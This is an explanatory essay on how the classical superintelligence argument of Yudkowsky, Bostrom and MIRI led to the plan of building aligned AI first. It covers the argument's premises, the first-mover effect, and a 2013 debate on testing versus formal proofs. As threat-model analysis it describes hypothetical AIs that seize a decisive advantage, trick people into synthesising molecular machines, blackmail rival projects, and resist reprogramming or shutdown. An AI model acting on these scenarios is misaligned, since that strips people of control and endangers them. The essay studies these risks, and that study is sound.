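# How the classical superintelligence argument led to the plan of building aligned AI first

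## What did the classical argument say?

The classical superintelligence argument gives reasons to expect that the first AI to far exceed human ability would determine what becomes of humanity, and that the outcome would be very bad unless its makers had already solved the hard technical problem of giving it good goals. A small circle of writers developed the argument between about 2000 and 2014. Most of them worked at the University of Oxford or at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) until January 2013. The plan they drew from the argument was for a careful team to work out how to give an AI good goals and then build the first superintelligence, or at least an AI able to keep anyone else from making a dangerous one.

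### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can learn and do most cognitive work that people can do. Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, one such system could take up bookkeeping, then contract law, then molecular biology. A superintelligence far exceeds people in nearly all such work. For example, it might produce in a week the research that a large university produces in a decade. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The writers in this circle thought most about a local fast takeoff, in which one project makes this transition in days to months while the rest of the world stays behind. For example, a laboratory's system might match one good engineer in March and outperform the world's whole scientific workforce by May.

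The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two terms for what might come next. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In an online discussion of the idea led by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a smaller example, since a few hundred men had twice brought down a state of millions. Others objected that disease and local allies had helped the Spaniards a good deal. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines the second term, a singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The term is neutral and covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent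 machine that nobody could thwart.

Value loading is the task of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, so that it keeps them as it grows more capable. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) describes a failure in which programmers give an AI the final goal "make people happy" and it turns everyone's pleasure centers up to maximum. Friendly AI was the early name for a self-improving AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. For example, such an AI would still give human welfare its original weight after rewriting most of its own code. The capital letter distinguishes the technical term from the everyday word. SIAI glossed Friendly AI as "goal architectures for benevolence" in an announcement that appears in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

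### The premises

Six premises carry the argument.

1. A sufficiently capable AI can improve itself quickly, and each improvement helps it to make the next.
2. The gain stays inside one project, so rivals do not keep pace.
3. The leader can then decide the future.
4. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
5. Most goals give an agent reasons to seek power and resources.
6. Human values are complex, and getting them nearly right may lose most of what matters.

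Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded SIAI and did more than anyone to shape the argument there, published a compact version in May 2013. It consists of five theses: intelligence explosion (premise 1), orthogonality (premise 4), convergent instrumental goals (premise 5), and complexity of value and fragility of value (together, premise 6). He presented all five as answers to purely factual questions about AI. They don't include premises 2 and 3, although the strategy he then drew depends on both. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the main source for those two premises and for the full-length argument. It has a chapter on whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

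I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, when he suggested that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues retell the idea, adding that these machines would then spot further improvements and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. In Yudkowsky's 2013 version, a smart enough AI gets large returns in thinking power from things it can do quickly, such as improving its own algorithms or buying (or stealing) server time, and it can reinvest those returns. He also claims that the AI would reach very high levels of intelligence before it ran out of quick improvements. MIRI's *Four Background Claims*, a later statement of the same outlook, explains why there should be so much room above the human level. It would be odd if people were perfectly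 designed reasoners, just as it would be odd if no airplane could outfly a bird, and physics seems to permit a simulated human brain that runs thousands of times faster than a real one.

Rapid self-improvement does not by itself put one project in charge. Grace pointed out that the copies of an AI could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different owners across society might control them. New technologies usually spread in this way, and Premise 2 is that AI would be an exception. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the matter with Yudkowsky in late 2008, illustrated the idea he was questioning with an imaginary firm, UberTool, whose tools keep improving one another until the firm dominates most industries. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted the example in their book of the debate.

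The speed of takeoff determines how much of an advantage a head start gives. In Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, leading projects in past technology races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one ten weeks behind the other. At any given moment, the leader is about 7% more capable if capability doubles every two years, but about a thousand times more capable if it doubles every week. In a fast takeoff, then, a second project might begin its own takeoff before the first had finished and still be far too weak to compete when the first reached superintelligence.

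Premise 3 concerns what the leader could do with such a lead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas because people have cleverer brains. MIRI accepted that an AI would trade with humanity at first. An AI built to collect stamps, for example, would probably start by earning money to buy them. But a selfish actor trades only while it gains more from trading than from taking, and an AI that could turn any matter it liked into stamps would no longer need to buy them. Bostrom added that whoever held a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up, and that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever. According to Grace, he also thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive advantage this way.

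The premises so far are about power. They are compatible with a wonderful future if the leading AI has good goals. The remaining premises are about why one should not count on it having them.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent could have almost any set of preferences and still be highly intelligent and effective in acting on them. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a powerful reasoner that always chooses whatever leads to the greatest expected number of paperclips. MIRI argued that such a system would use its existing goals to decide whether to change them. This was a reply to the objection that a superintelligence would notice how pointless its goal was and change it. For example, an AI that ranks plans by whether they lead to a cure for cancer would alter its own goals only if it predicted that doing so would lead to a cure. It might understand that its programmers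 had meant something else, but nothing in its design would make it act on that understanding.

The thesis of convergent instrumental goals is that most strange goals would lead an AI to interfere with people, because very different final goals call for the same means. MIRI observed that someone who wants to fill a galaxy with happy beings needs matter and energy, and so does a paperclip maximizer. People are made of matter and live off energy, so an AI could endanger them without disliking them. In the cancer example, the fastest way to rid the world of cancer might involve kidnapping people for experiments and resisting any attempt to reprogram the system, since reprogramming would slow the work. The thesis covers most goals, but not all. By orthogonality, one could also build an agent whose final goals forbid it to harm anyone, which is why proponents of the argument thought Friendly AI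 was possible.

Proponents of the argument also thought alignment would be difficult, because they saw human values as complex and fragile. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a full description of something. Yudkowsky claimed that human preferences would need a long program even if people had thought everything through and settled on what they wanted. A goal picked at random would therefore almost never include a diverse civilization of beings with interesting lives.

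The fragility claim is that losing any one of several parts of human value would remove almost everything worth having from the future, even if the rest were preserved. Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's list that dialing nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly does not connect the caller to somebody who is 90% similar to him. His other example was an alien species that shares nearly all human values but has a much weaker sense of boredom. It might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience over and over with slightly different pixel colors. On this view, a Friendly AI project has to reach a threshold, and successive 10% improvements are not enough.

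### The people behind it

Yudkowsky and the staff of SIAI, later MIRI, held the whole set of premises. Bostrom, the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and several of his colleagues there held them too, though with more hedging. The two groups drew on each other's work. Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited, and when he set out the orthogonality thesis in 2013, he referred readers to Bostrom and to Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford. For convergent instrumental goals, he also cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

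Bostrom and MIRI were surer of some steps than others. In a review of *Superintelligence*, Miles Brundage quotes Bostrom's concession that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded"; Bostrom claimed that a fast or moderate one deserved serious attention. MIRI said it had no strong beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive, beyond expecting it within a century or so. It called the claim about AI gaining a decisive advantage the most uncertain of its four background claims, but still expected the answer to be "a clear 'yes.'"

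SIAI started from the opposite of premise 4. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In a January 2024 account of its history, MIRI described the original goal as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Seven months before the founding, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) had proposed that programmers create a "seed AI", at first less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. His target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. He wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out the human race.

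Yudkowsky changed his mind over about two years, and later wrote a self-critical account of it in a series of blog posts. In 2000 he believed he had shown that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was right at all. Then, as he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realized that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life turned out to have no meaning, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was funding SIAI. Yudkowsky thought this was a small flaw in his theory and tried to fix it with a fallback morality that programmers could write into the machine. SIAI's formal mission included the word "Friendly" in these early years, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) discussed the subject in length and technical detail, but he still regarded it as a precaution.

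In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky says he changed his mind when he began to think of intelligence more abstractly, as a process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Such a process steers toward whatever its goal system specifies, and he saw no reason why those goals would be moral. He concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and converted everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates this realization to late 2002 and adds that he knew at once he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code. MIRI says that around 2003 it turned to what is now called the alignment problem.

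*The Plan to Singularity* had already called for a dedicated group to bring about the first superintelligence, in time to prevent a catastrophe that someone else's technology would otherwise cause. That part of the old plan did not depend on the new premises. After 2003 the feared catastrophe was an AI with the wrong goals, and the case for building superintelligence first had to be made again on different grounds. The six premises are claims about what machines can do and what would happen if someone built them. They do not cover who should build a superintelligence, or whether anyone should, so what to do if they are true is a separate question.

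## Why did the first superintelligence have to be an aligned one?

The six premises describe what a superintelligence could do and what it would probably want. Whether anyone can act on them depends partly on how many people would have to cooperate. Yudkowsky took up that question in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he had drafted by August 2006. In the tenth section, he sorted plans for reducing a risk by who has to take part, and argued that the abilities of AI determine which kind of plan can work.

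### Who has to take part

A local strategy is one that a single group can carry out, given enough will, talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs the support of most members of a large existing body, such as a parliament, a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because one person or small group can wreck it by refusing. For example, developing a vaccine is local, passing a carbon tax is majoritarian, and making sure nobody ever uses a cheap doomsday weapon is unanimous.

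Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies hopeless, though he noted that people keep proposing them. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes work, but only over decades. Somebody has to start a movement, turn it into a recognized force in public policy and defeat the opposition, and much depends on luck. He warned that history books make success look more likely than it is, because they mostly cover the movements that had some effect and leave out the much larger number that had none. He thought nobody should start such a campaign unless they were willing to spend their whole life on it. He usually favored local strategies, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

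The advice so far is about effort and would apply to any global risk. For AI, Yudkowsky added that some strategies cannot work unless certain facts hold. He paired each strategy with two assumptions, one about the harm a hostile AI could do and one about the protection a Friendly AI could give.

| Strategy | What a hostile AI can do alone | What a Friendly AI can prevent | What people should do |
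|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Damage, but no global catastrophe | A Friendly majority of AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones | Get most developers to build Friendly AIs |
| Easy local | Damage, but no global catastrophe | One Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can block any number of hostile ones | Build at least one Friendly AI |
| Difficult local (first-mover effect) | Wipe out humanity, if it is the first past a key threshold | The first AI past the threshold can stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm | Make sure that the first AI is Friendly |
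| Unanimous | Wipe out humanity, whatever Friendly AIs do | No AI can stop researchers from building more AIs | Make sure that nobody ever builds a hostile AI |

The majoritarian row resembles civilization before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do harm but could not destroy everything. Most researchers would not want to build a hostile AI, so once somebody knew how to build a reliably Friendly one, the others would copy the method. Yudkowsky imagined laws that required researchers to publish their Friendliness strategies or punished those whose AIs caused damage. This approach could work even though such laws would not prevent every mistake. The easy local case would hold if institutions could reliably tell Friendly AIs from hostile ones and give the Friendly ones revocable powers.

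Both of these rows assume that no early AI could cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought people assume this because they picture an AI as an unusually gifted person, who might do a good deal of harm but could not overpower everybody else. He listed four reasons to expect something more abrupt:

- The distance from a village idiot to Einstein looks large to people, but it is a dot on the scale of possible minds.
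- Human ancestors made a great leap in practical effectiveness even though natural selection had been pushing on their genes at a roughly constant rate.
- An AI might suddenly acquire an enormous amount of extra hardware, for instance by taking over much of the internet.
- Self-improvement has a critical point. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, the process dies out, and if it leads to 1.0006 more, the process keeps growing.

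The two figures in the last item look almost the same, but after ten thousand rounds the shrinking process would run at about 0.25% of its original rate and the growing one at about 400 times its own.

Yudkowsky also sketched how a fast AI might get from thinking to acting. In his scenario, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. He guessed that this might take about a week, but said that he had imagined the scenario himself and that an AI with more time to think might find a better route.

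In Yudkowsky's view, whether one defector can cause a global catastrophe is a natural feature of the possible AI designs, and people can no more change it than they can change the speed of light. That seems too strong, because the harm an AI can do also depends on the world around it. A laboratory that screens its orders, for example, is harder to misuse than one that does not. Yudkowsky's answer was that an AI that found one path blocked would look for another, much as an intruder combines several small weaknesses to take control of a computer system. But this answer holds only if the AI is much cleverer than the people blocking it. So the choice of a row in the table depends on the first two premises of the classical argument, that improvement is fast and that it stays inside one project.

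### The first-mover effect

Yudkowsky called the case in the third row a first-mover effect, in which the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to reach some key threshold of intelligence. He gave three examples, each with a different threshold.

In one example, the threshold is the critical point of self-improvement. An AI that crosses it reaches superintelligence within weeks or less, before any other project is advanced enough to matter. In another, the threshold is what he called rapid infrastructure, meaning tools that let an AI act on the physical world as quickly as it thinks. Two AIs are almost level, but one solves protein folding three days before its rival and gets nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses those six hours to shut down the rival's research. His last example doesn't involve an intelligence explosion. An AI takes over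 the spare computing power of the internet, keeps other AIs from using it, and then holds back competing projects through economic dominance, blackmail or social manipulation.

The six-hour example weakens the common objection that a close race will produce a balance of power. If crossing the threshold lets the winner disable everyone else, the size of its lead hardly matters. But the example assumes that crossing gives a decisive advantage within hours. Yudkowsky's main evidence that such thresholds exist was the human species. Chimpanzees came very close by evolutionary standards, but humans ended up with all the technology because they got there slightly earlier. This is a rather loose precedent for one project beating others, because the human advantage took a very long time to build up and belonged to a species whose members competed with one another throughout.

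If there is a first-mover effect, somebody only has to get Friendly AI right in one place and at one time, but they have to do it on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky called the technical challenge extremely difficult. He could not calculate the odds of a sharp jump in intelligence, but he thought jumps were likely and concluded that the first AI had to be Friendly.

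In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger call a solution local if it makes only one AI safe. Alignment is local by that definition, and it would not change the course of history, because other AIs with other properties would follow. Turchin and Denkenberger see two ways for it to become global. An international agreement could spread it to everybody, or the first aligned AI could become the only power in the world. Yudkowsky's strategy is local in a different sense, because one group can carry it out, but it protects everyone only if the result is global.

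### Dealing from the deck

In the fourth row, a single AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly ones, and no AI can stop researchers from building more. Yudkowsky compared building AIs in this situation to dealing cards from a deck, with the ace of clubs as the AI that kills everyone. Whoever keeps dealing will eventually turn it up, however many good cards come first. Humanity would be doomed in such a world, so he was glad that this combination of abilities seemed unlikely.

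Even a low risk from each new AI would add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each one has a 1% chance of being fatal to humanity. Humanity then has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred AIs, and less than a 1% chance of surviving five hundred. Halving the risk of each AI only doubles the number that humanity can expect to survive, so the only lasting solution is to stop anyone from building more AIs that carry such a risk.

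He used the same image against a proposal that sounds much safer, building AIs that choose not to increase their abilities past a fixed point. If these capped AIs can neither defeat uncapped ones nor keep people from making them, they don't change the chance that the next card is the ace of clubs. Researchers keep dealing until they turn up a superintelligence, which may be the ace of clubs or, if they are lucky, the ace of hearts. By this reasoning, a harmless AI improves long-term safety only if it affects what gets built later.

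This argument holds only if capped AIs can't prevent uncapped ones, and several people have proposed building a capped AI that could. Turchin and Denkenberger describe Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a system that does not improve itself but controls enough of the world to keep others from creating dangerous AIs. They also cite Kaj Sotala's argument that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without improving itself, if it were good enough at designing weapons or at political planning. So the deck-of-cards argument supports aligning the first AI that can prevent later uncapped ones, which might be a superintelligence or something much more limited.

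The image also assumes that the dealing continues. Yudkowsky defended this assumption by saying he found it implausible that humanity could last for thousands or even billions of years without a smarter mind ever appearing. He also compared civilization to a pen standing on its tip, which must eventually fall into either greater intelligence or extinction, though he admitted that the comparison had logical holes. Even if it is right, it concerns a very long stretch of time, so it doesn't show whether people could put off building a smarter mind for fifty years.

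### The two lemmas of 2013

The chapter explains why the first AI would have to be Friendly. In a May 2013 post, MIRI explained in more detail why it would not be Friendly by default. MIRI derived two lemmas, or intermediate conclusions, from five theses, and drew two pieces of strategic advice from the lemmas.

Under the lemma of indirect normativity, a term from Bostrom, a self-improving AI should work out what is right by studying how people make decisions and then idealizing that process. It might ask, for example, what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew and understood their own thinking. Programmers should not instead give the AI a list of things that seem good to them, because if human values are complex and fragile, any list will leave out something essential. For instance, an AI given the goal of making people happy might stimulate their pleasure centers.

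Yudkowsky had made a similar point in his chapter. He imagined that Charles Babbage had lived before Copernicus and that the programmers of that time had built a general AI. They would have believed that the Sun goes around the Earth. If they had programmed that belief into the AI, it would have been stuck with their mistake, but if they had taught it to reason from evidence, it could have found the truth. He thought that programming an AI to bring about communism, libertarianism or any other favorite system would be the same sort of mistake, because it would fix the means in advance and keep the AI from discovering that the system made people miserable.

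The builders' personal virtue therefore matters less than one might expect. MIRI imagined two projects that both carry out indirect normativity correctly, one with researchers who are 20% nicer and kinder. It hoped the results would be about equally good, since both AIs would consult humanity rather than their programmers' tastes. This is also why MIRI said it worried less about "bad" actors building superintelligence first than about nobody knowing how to build a self-modifying AI with known and stable preferences. The "careful" team of the build-first strategy is careful chiefly in the engineering sense, since a kind team with a sloppy design would also kill everyone.

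The other lemma is called "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness". The difficulty is bounded because, by the orthogonality thesis, some design for a Friendly AI exists and people could in principle find it. It is extra because it comes on top of the difficulty of building a self-improving AI. Part of the extra work is getting the goals right, but MIRI thought the larger part was probably making the rest of the system clean enough for those goals to survive a billion self-modifications in a row.

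If an AI goes through a billion modifications, and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals (again, these numbers are invented), the goals survive the whole series with a probability of only about 37%. Raising that to 90% requires an error rate of roughly one in ten billion. Testing could never establish a rate that low, which helps to explain why MIRI turned to mathematics.

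A Friendly AI might have to be better at modifying itself than the simplest AI that could start an intelligence explosion. MIRI saw the obvious objection that an AI clever enough to modify itself cleanly will want to do so anyway, to keep its goals. But an explosion might begin with something less clever, such as a program that rewrites itself by genetic algorithms, which make random changes to code and keep the variants that perform best. Nothing in that process protects a particular set of goals. A careless project could therefore finish before a careful one with the same people and money.

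MIRI therefore argued that work on indirect normativity and stable self-improvement should start as early as possible, because basic research is slow and this research had hardly begun. Nobody, according to MIRI, could yet describe how to do these things even with infinite computing power. A Friendly AI project would also need some advantage over less careful competitors, and MIRI was not willing to leave that to chance. It thought the advantage might come more from gathering the smartest researchers than from owning giant supercomputers. Without a deliberate effort, the less careful projects would have a lead too great for casual altruism to overcome.

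The post doesn't estimate how much harder it is to build a Friendly AI than a careless one. A modest lead would be enough if a Friendly AI took 5% longer, but if it took three times as long, no ordinary lead would be enough and advice to seek one would have little practical value. If the post's theses are right, it shows that a Friendly AI project needs an advantage, but it does not show that anyone could get one.

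### Does preparing for a sharp jump cost anything?

Yudkowsky argued that even people who doubted a jump in intelligence was coming had reason to plan around one, because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. A plan for slow-growing AI fails catastrophically if there is a first-mover effect, whereas a plan for a first mover should leave people no worse off if the jump never comes. He accepted this as a requirement for his own strategy.

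He compared it to building a bridge. A bridge designed for trucks will also carry cars, but one designed for cars may not carry trucks. In the same way, an AI that stays Friendly under extreme conditions will probably stay Friendly under mild ones. He added that fast-growing AIs are technically harder to deal with, so work on them needs to start earlier. Sharp jumps are also counterintuitive, so he suspected that people would settle for comfortable assumptions and undemanding designs. He said that if no jump came, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly, and the earlier technical work would still be useful.

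Yudkowsky applied the same test to a rival plan. Some people hoped that enhanced humans would arrive before AI and solve the problem better than ordinary humans could. Yudkowsky had considered working on enhancement early in his career, but decided it would probably come too late. He thought building AI would be easier than upgrading the brain, just as building a 747 from scratch is easier than inflating a bird to the size of one. He would not accept a plan that failed catastrophically if enhancement took longer than AI. He was less sure of this than of his main conclusion, and said he might change jobs if somebody found an easier and safer way to enhance people that was also powerful enough.

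Wei Dai, who had argued against SIAI's plan since 2004, returned to the question in *relitigating the race to build friendly ai* (2025). He had once suggested producing more geniuses through cloning or embryo selection and trying to delay AI until they grew up. One commenter answered that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so a world with more of them would probably end up in the same situation sooner.

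How good is the robustness argument? The following example is invented, but it brings out what the argument needs. Let p be the probability of a first-mover effect. The local plan succeeds with chance a if the effect is real and with chance b if it is not. The majoritarian plan succeeds with chance 0 if the effect is real, because one careless developer is enough to ruin everything, and with chance c if it is not. The overall chances of success are then:

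- Local plan: pa + (1 − p)b
- Majoritarian plan: (1 − p)c

The local plan is better when pa > (1 − p)(c − b), or equivalently, when p/(1 − p) > (c − b)/a.

If a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.2 divided by 0.1, or 2, so the local plan is better only if p is more than two thirds. Someone who thinks a first-mover effect is no more likely than not should therefore choose the majoritarian plan. If b and c are equal, however, the right-hand side is zero, and the local plan is better for any p above zero. This is Yudkowsky's argument. It works even for people who think a sharp jump is very unlikely, but only if preparing for one doesn't reduce the chance of success in a world without jumps.

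His bridge analogy is a good reason to think that the technical work carries over, but a weaker reason to think that everything else does. By his own account, a majoritarian strategy takes decades and somebody's whole life. A group that spends those decades on mathematics, and then notices that no jump has come, can't just switch to a political movement that nobody has built. Secrecy would make this worse, since a team that hides its results to protect its lead gives other developers less to copy. A truck bridge also costs more than a car bridge. If many companies are building AIs and the highly robust design is slow or expensive, most of them may choose something else. All of this pushes b below c.

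The size of a matters just as much. If it is 0.01 instead of 0.1 and the other figures stay the same, p has to be above 95%. This creates some tension within the strategy, because the more its supporters stressed the extreme difficulty of Friendly AI, the lower they should have set a. Dai also argued for a low figure because a small team working fast and in secret cannot rely on checking its own design. Cryptographers have published security proofs for widely used systems, which any rival could attack, and still found years later that an assumption was wrong. Another participant in the discussion thought this argument would wrongly imply that experts cannot build secure systems, when they do manage to build ones that are probably secure, within stated limits.

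Giving the majoritarian plan zero chance of success in the first-mover case also favors Yudkowsky's side. Laws and shared standards might make it somewhat more likely that the first AI to cross the threshold is a Friendly one, whoever builds it. If they gave the plan a 5% chance in that case, the required p in the original example would rise from two thirds to 80%.

None of these numbers is a measurement, and people could also pursue both plans at once. But the example separates two claims that the argument tends to combine. The first is that a small group of researchers should study the hard case early. This is easy to accept, because the work takes few resources and the results are probably useful anyway. The second is that a movement should put most of its hopes in one project, and accept secrecy and speed for the sake of a lead. This is much harder to justify, because it requires either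 a high p or a good reason to believe that b is as large as c.

### From "must be aligned" to "we should build it"

Suppose all six premises are true and there is a first-mover effect. Then if anyone builds a superintelligence, the first one has to be aligned, or humanity loses nearly everything. This requirement for a good outcome doesn't specify who would build the superintelligence, and it would still hold if nobody ever built one.

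A person who accepted every premise of the classical argument could support any of several quite different plans. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a 2016 list by Daniel Dewey of ways to handle the AIs that might follow the first: international coordination, a sovereign AI that acts on its own judgment, a human project that uses AI to gain power, and some other decisive technological advantage. Only some of these involve a superintelligence that is free to act as it sees fit.

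SIAI made the further step early on and without much ceremony. An AI-generated history of the organization, which a participant pasted into the discussion of Dai's post, quotes a video from about 2011 in which Yudkowsky explained the founding idea. To get a Friendly AI, somebody had to build one, and SIAI was going to be that somebody. For this to be a sound inference, at least three more claims have to be true. They can be called bridging premises:

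1. Safety cannot be added late.
2. A careful team can get a lead over the others and keep it.
3. Stopping everyone is not feasible.

The case for a separate project depends on the claim that safety cannot be added late. Otherwise, researchers could work out alignment while somebody else built the AI, then hand over the solution. Yudkowsky denied that Friendliness was a module that could be plugged into a finished design, and the lemma about extra difficulty supports his view, since it requires the whole system to be clean. Neither source rules out the possibility that a leading developer could learn what it needs to know in time to start again.

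The 2013 post says that a Friendly AI project must have an advantage, but a small nonprofit had no obvious way to outrun governments and large companies. If a careful team could not get ahead, its best course might be to help whoever was ahead or to spread its methods widely. Racing and failing could even do harm by encouraging others to hurry. The commenter who defended the plan against Dai doubted that it had made others hurry, and guessed that DeepMind's founders never saw MIRI as a competitor in building powerful AI. He thought it more plausible that talking publicly about superintelligence had sped things up.

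The rest of the plan depends on the claim that stopping is not feasible. If the world could delay superintelligence for long enough, racing to build a safe one would be an unnecessary gamble. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky classed slowing down a dangerous technology as a majoritarian strategy, which is difficult, and halting it as a unanimous one, which is usually impossible. He preferred to ask which technologies people could speed up or slow down relative to others. A decade later, Turchin and Denkenberger still reported that few people argued for a global ban on AI, because it seemed unworkable and likely to help bad actors. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* relays a similar worry from the writer Scott Alexander, that slowing down would mostly hold back careful developers and let reckless ones get there first. But a ban needs unanimous consent only if nobody can enforce it.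 A coalition that controlled something essential to building AI could impose a ban on countries that refused, which would make it a majoritarian strategy.

The plan depends heavily on this last premise. In the exchange with Dai, a participant with some sympathy for the old strategy said that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to do it anyway, it might be right to build it first, given a way to make it aligned. Yudkowsky later gave up the idea of building first but kept most of his beliefs about what superintelligence would do. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book against building it at all. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page of the book's online supplement, rejects the plan that SIAI had adopted some twenty years earlier. According to the page, AI researchers currently have almost no chance of success, so the winner's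 good intentions would make no difference. It adds that stopping is possible and might not be very hard.

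## Why solve alignment in theory before building?

The first bridging premise is that developers cannot add safety late. Yudkowsky defended it at length at an October 2013 meeting about MIRI's strategy, and MIRI (2014) published a transcript. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, supported him. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting because he and two others kept agreeing that MIRI's strategy was bad: Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

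Yudkowsky said that a group other than MIRI could build a Friendly AI, but its builders would have to work with extreme care from the ground up. He had never had much hope of making another project's AI safe by bringing it results thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture from the one they would use if they only wanted something that worked. He expected the easiest route to AGI to be a massive kludge of machine learning and narrow programs, which no one would design with safety in mind.

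### Why testing would not be enough

Yudkowsky worried most about self-modification. When an ordinary program learns, it changes some stored numbers, but its learning procedure stays the same. An AI that rewrites its own code can also change that procedure, including the part that decides which changes to make next. Yudkowsky therefore treated every rewrite as a potential critical failure. One error in the wrong place could distort the system's purpose, and all later versions would inherit that distortion.

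Steinhardt asked why an AI's values should be more fragile than its beliefs, since the same faults could damage both. Yudkowsky answered that observations can correct beliefs. If an AI comes to think things fall upward, it will make bad predictions, and either the undamaged parts of the system will detect the error or the whole system will stop working. But if a fault alters a tenth of its utility function, the numerical ranking of outcomes that it acts on, no observation will ever contradict the new ranking, and the other nine tenths provide no way to detect the fault. This is probably the best argument in the conversation. If it is right, an AI can become steadily more competent while its goals drift, with no sign of the drift in its performance.

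He also worried about what he called context change. He imagined an AI whose goal is to produce smiles, but which at first can do so only by making people happy. It does this ten thousand times, and its programmers, who see only its behavior, take it for kindness. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and it covers everything in tiny smiley faces.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI very strange, because it would need a detailed model of what pleases people in order to make them smile, yet its goal was so crude. Steinhardt added that the world changes all the time, and that an architecture unable to cope with change would never get near superintelligence. Amodei suggested that most AIs capable of ending the world might fail earlier and more harmlessly, for instance because they had developed in a virtual world and misunderstood the real one. Yudkowsky replied that the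 AI in his example knows that a smiley face isn't a happy person, and that the programmers are the ones who misunderstand. He said that working is necessary but not sufficient for an AI to be safe.

Steinhardt's point has some merit, because a system that has handled many changes can be trusted a little more to handle the next one. But its record is mostly evidence of competence, and Yudkowsky was worried about its aims.

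Yudkowsky accepted statistical evidence where its assumptions hold. If a thousand independent trials from the same distribution had all gone well, he would accept that the next had less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. But testers could only examine a superintelligence while it was weaker, so their trials would not come from the same distribution as its later behavior. Even if they did, a tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can only be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Yudkowsky spoke of pushing a guarantee to 99.99999%, which would take about thirty million trials without a failure.

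Yudkowsky said he wanted something narrower than a mathematical proof that the AI will behave well in the world. Formal logic is a bad fit for the outside world, so the AI would reason about the world with probabilities. The proofs would be about the AI's own reasoning, above all the core that governs self-modification. The original design might still be wrong, but each rewrite would not add a new chance of error. Steinhardt doubted that formal methods would extend that far. Muehlhauser had mentioned Mars probes, whose engineers prove some properties, test others and add spare hardware, and Steinhardt pointed out that space is an unusually easy environment because there isn't much in it. Amodei summed up the disagreement as whether, when faced with something far more complicated than a Mars rover, one should try harder for formal guarantees or move away from them.

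With most technologies, engineers find and repair the remaining faults after release. MIRI did not expect to get that chance with AI, since an AI with almost any goal has reason to stop people from changing it. To show the difficulty, Yudkowsky asked Steinhardt to describe an AI that pursues a goal but does nothing to keep people from pressing its shutdown button. If the AI is stacking red blocks as high as it can, for example, shutting down would mean a lower stack, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

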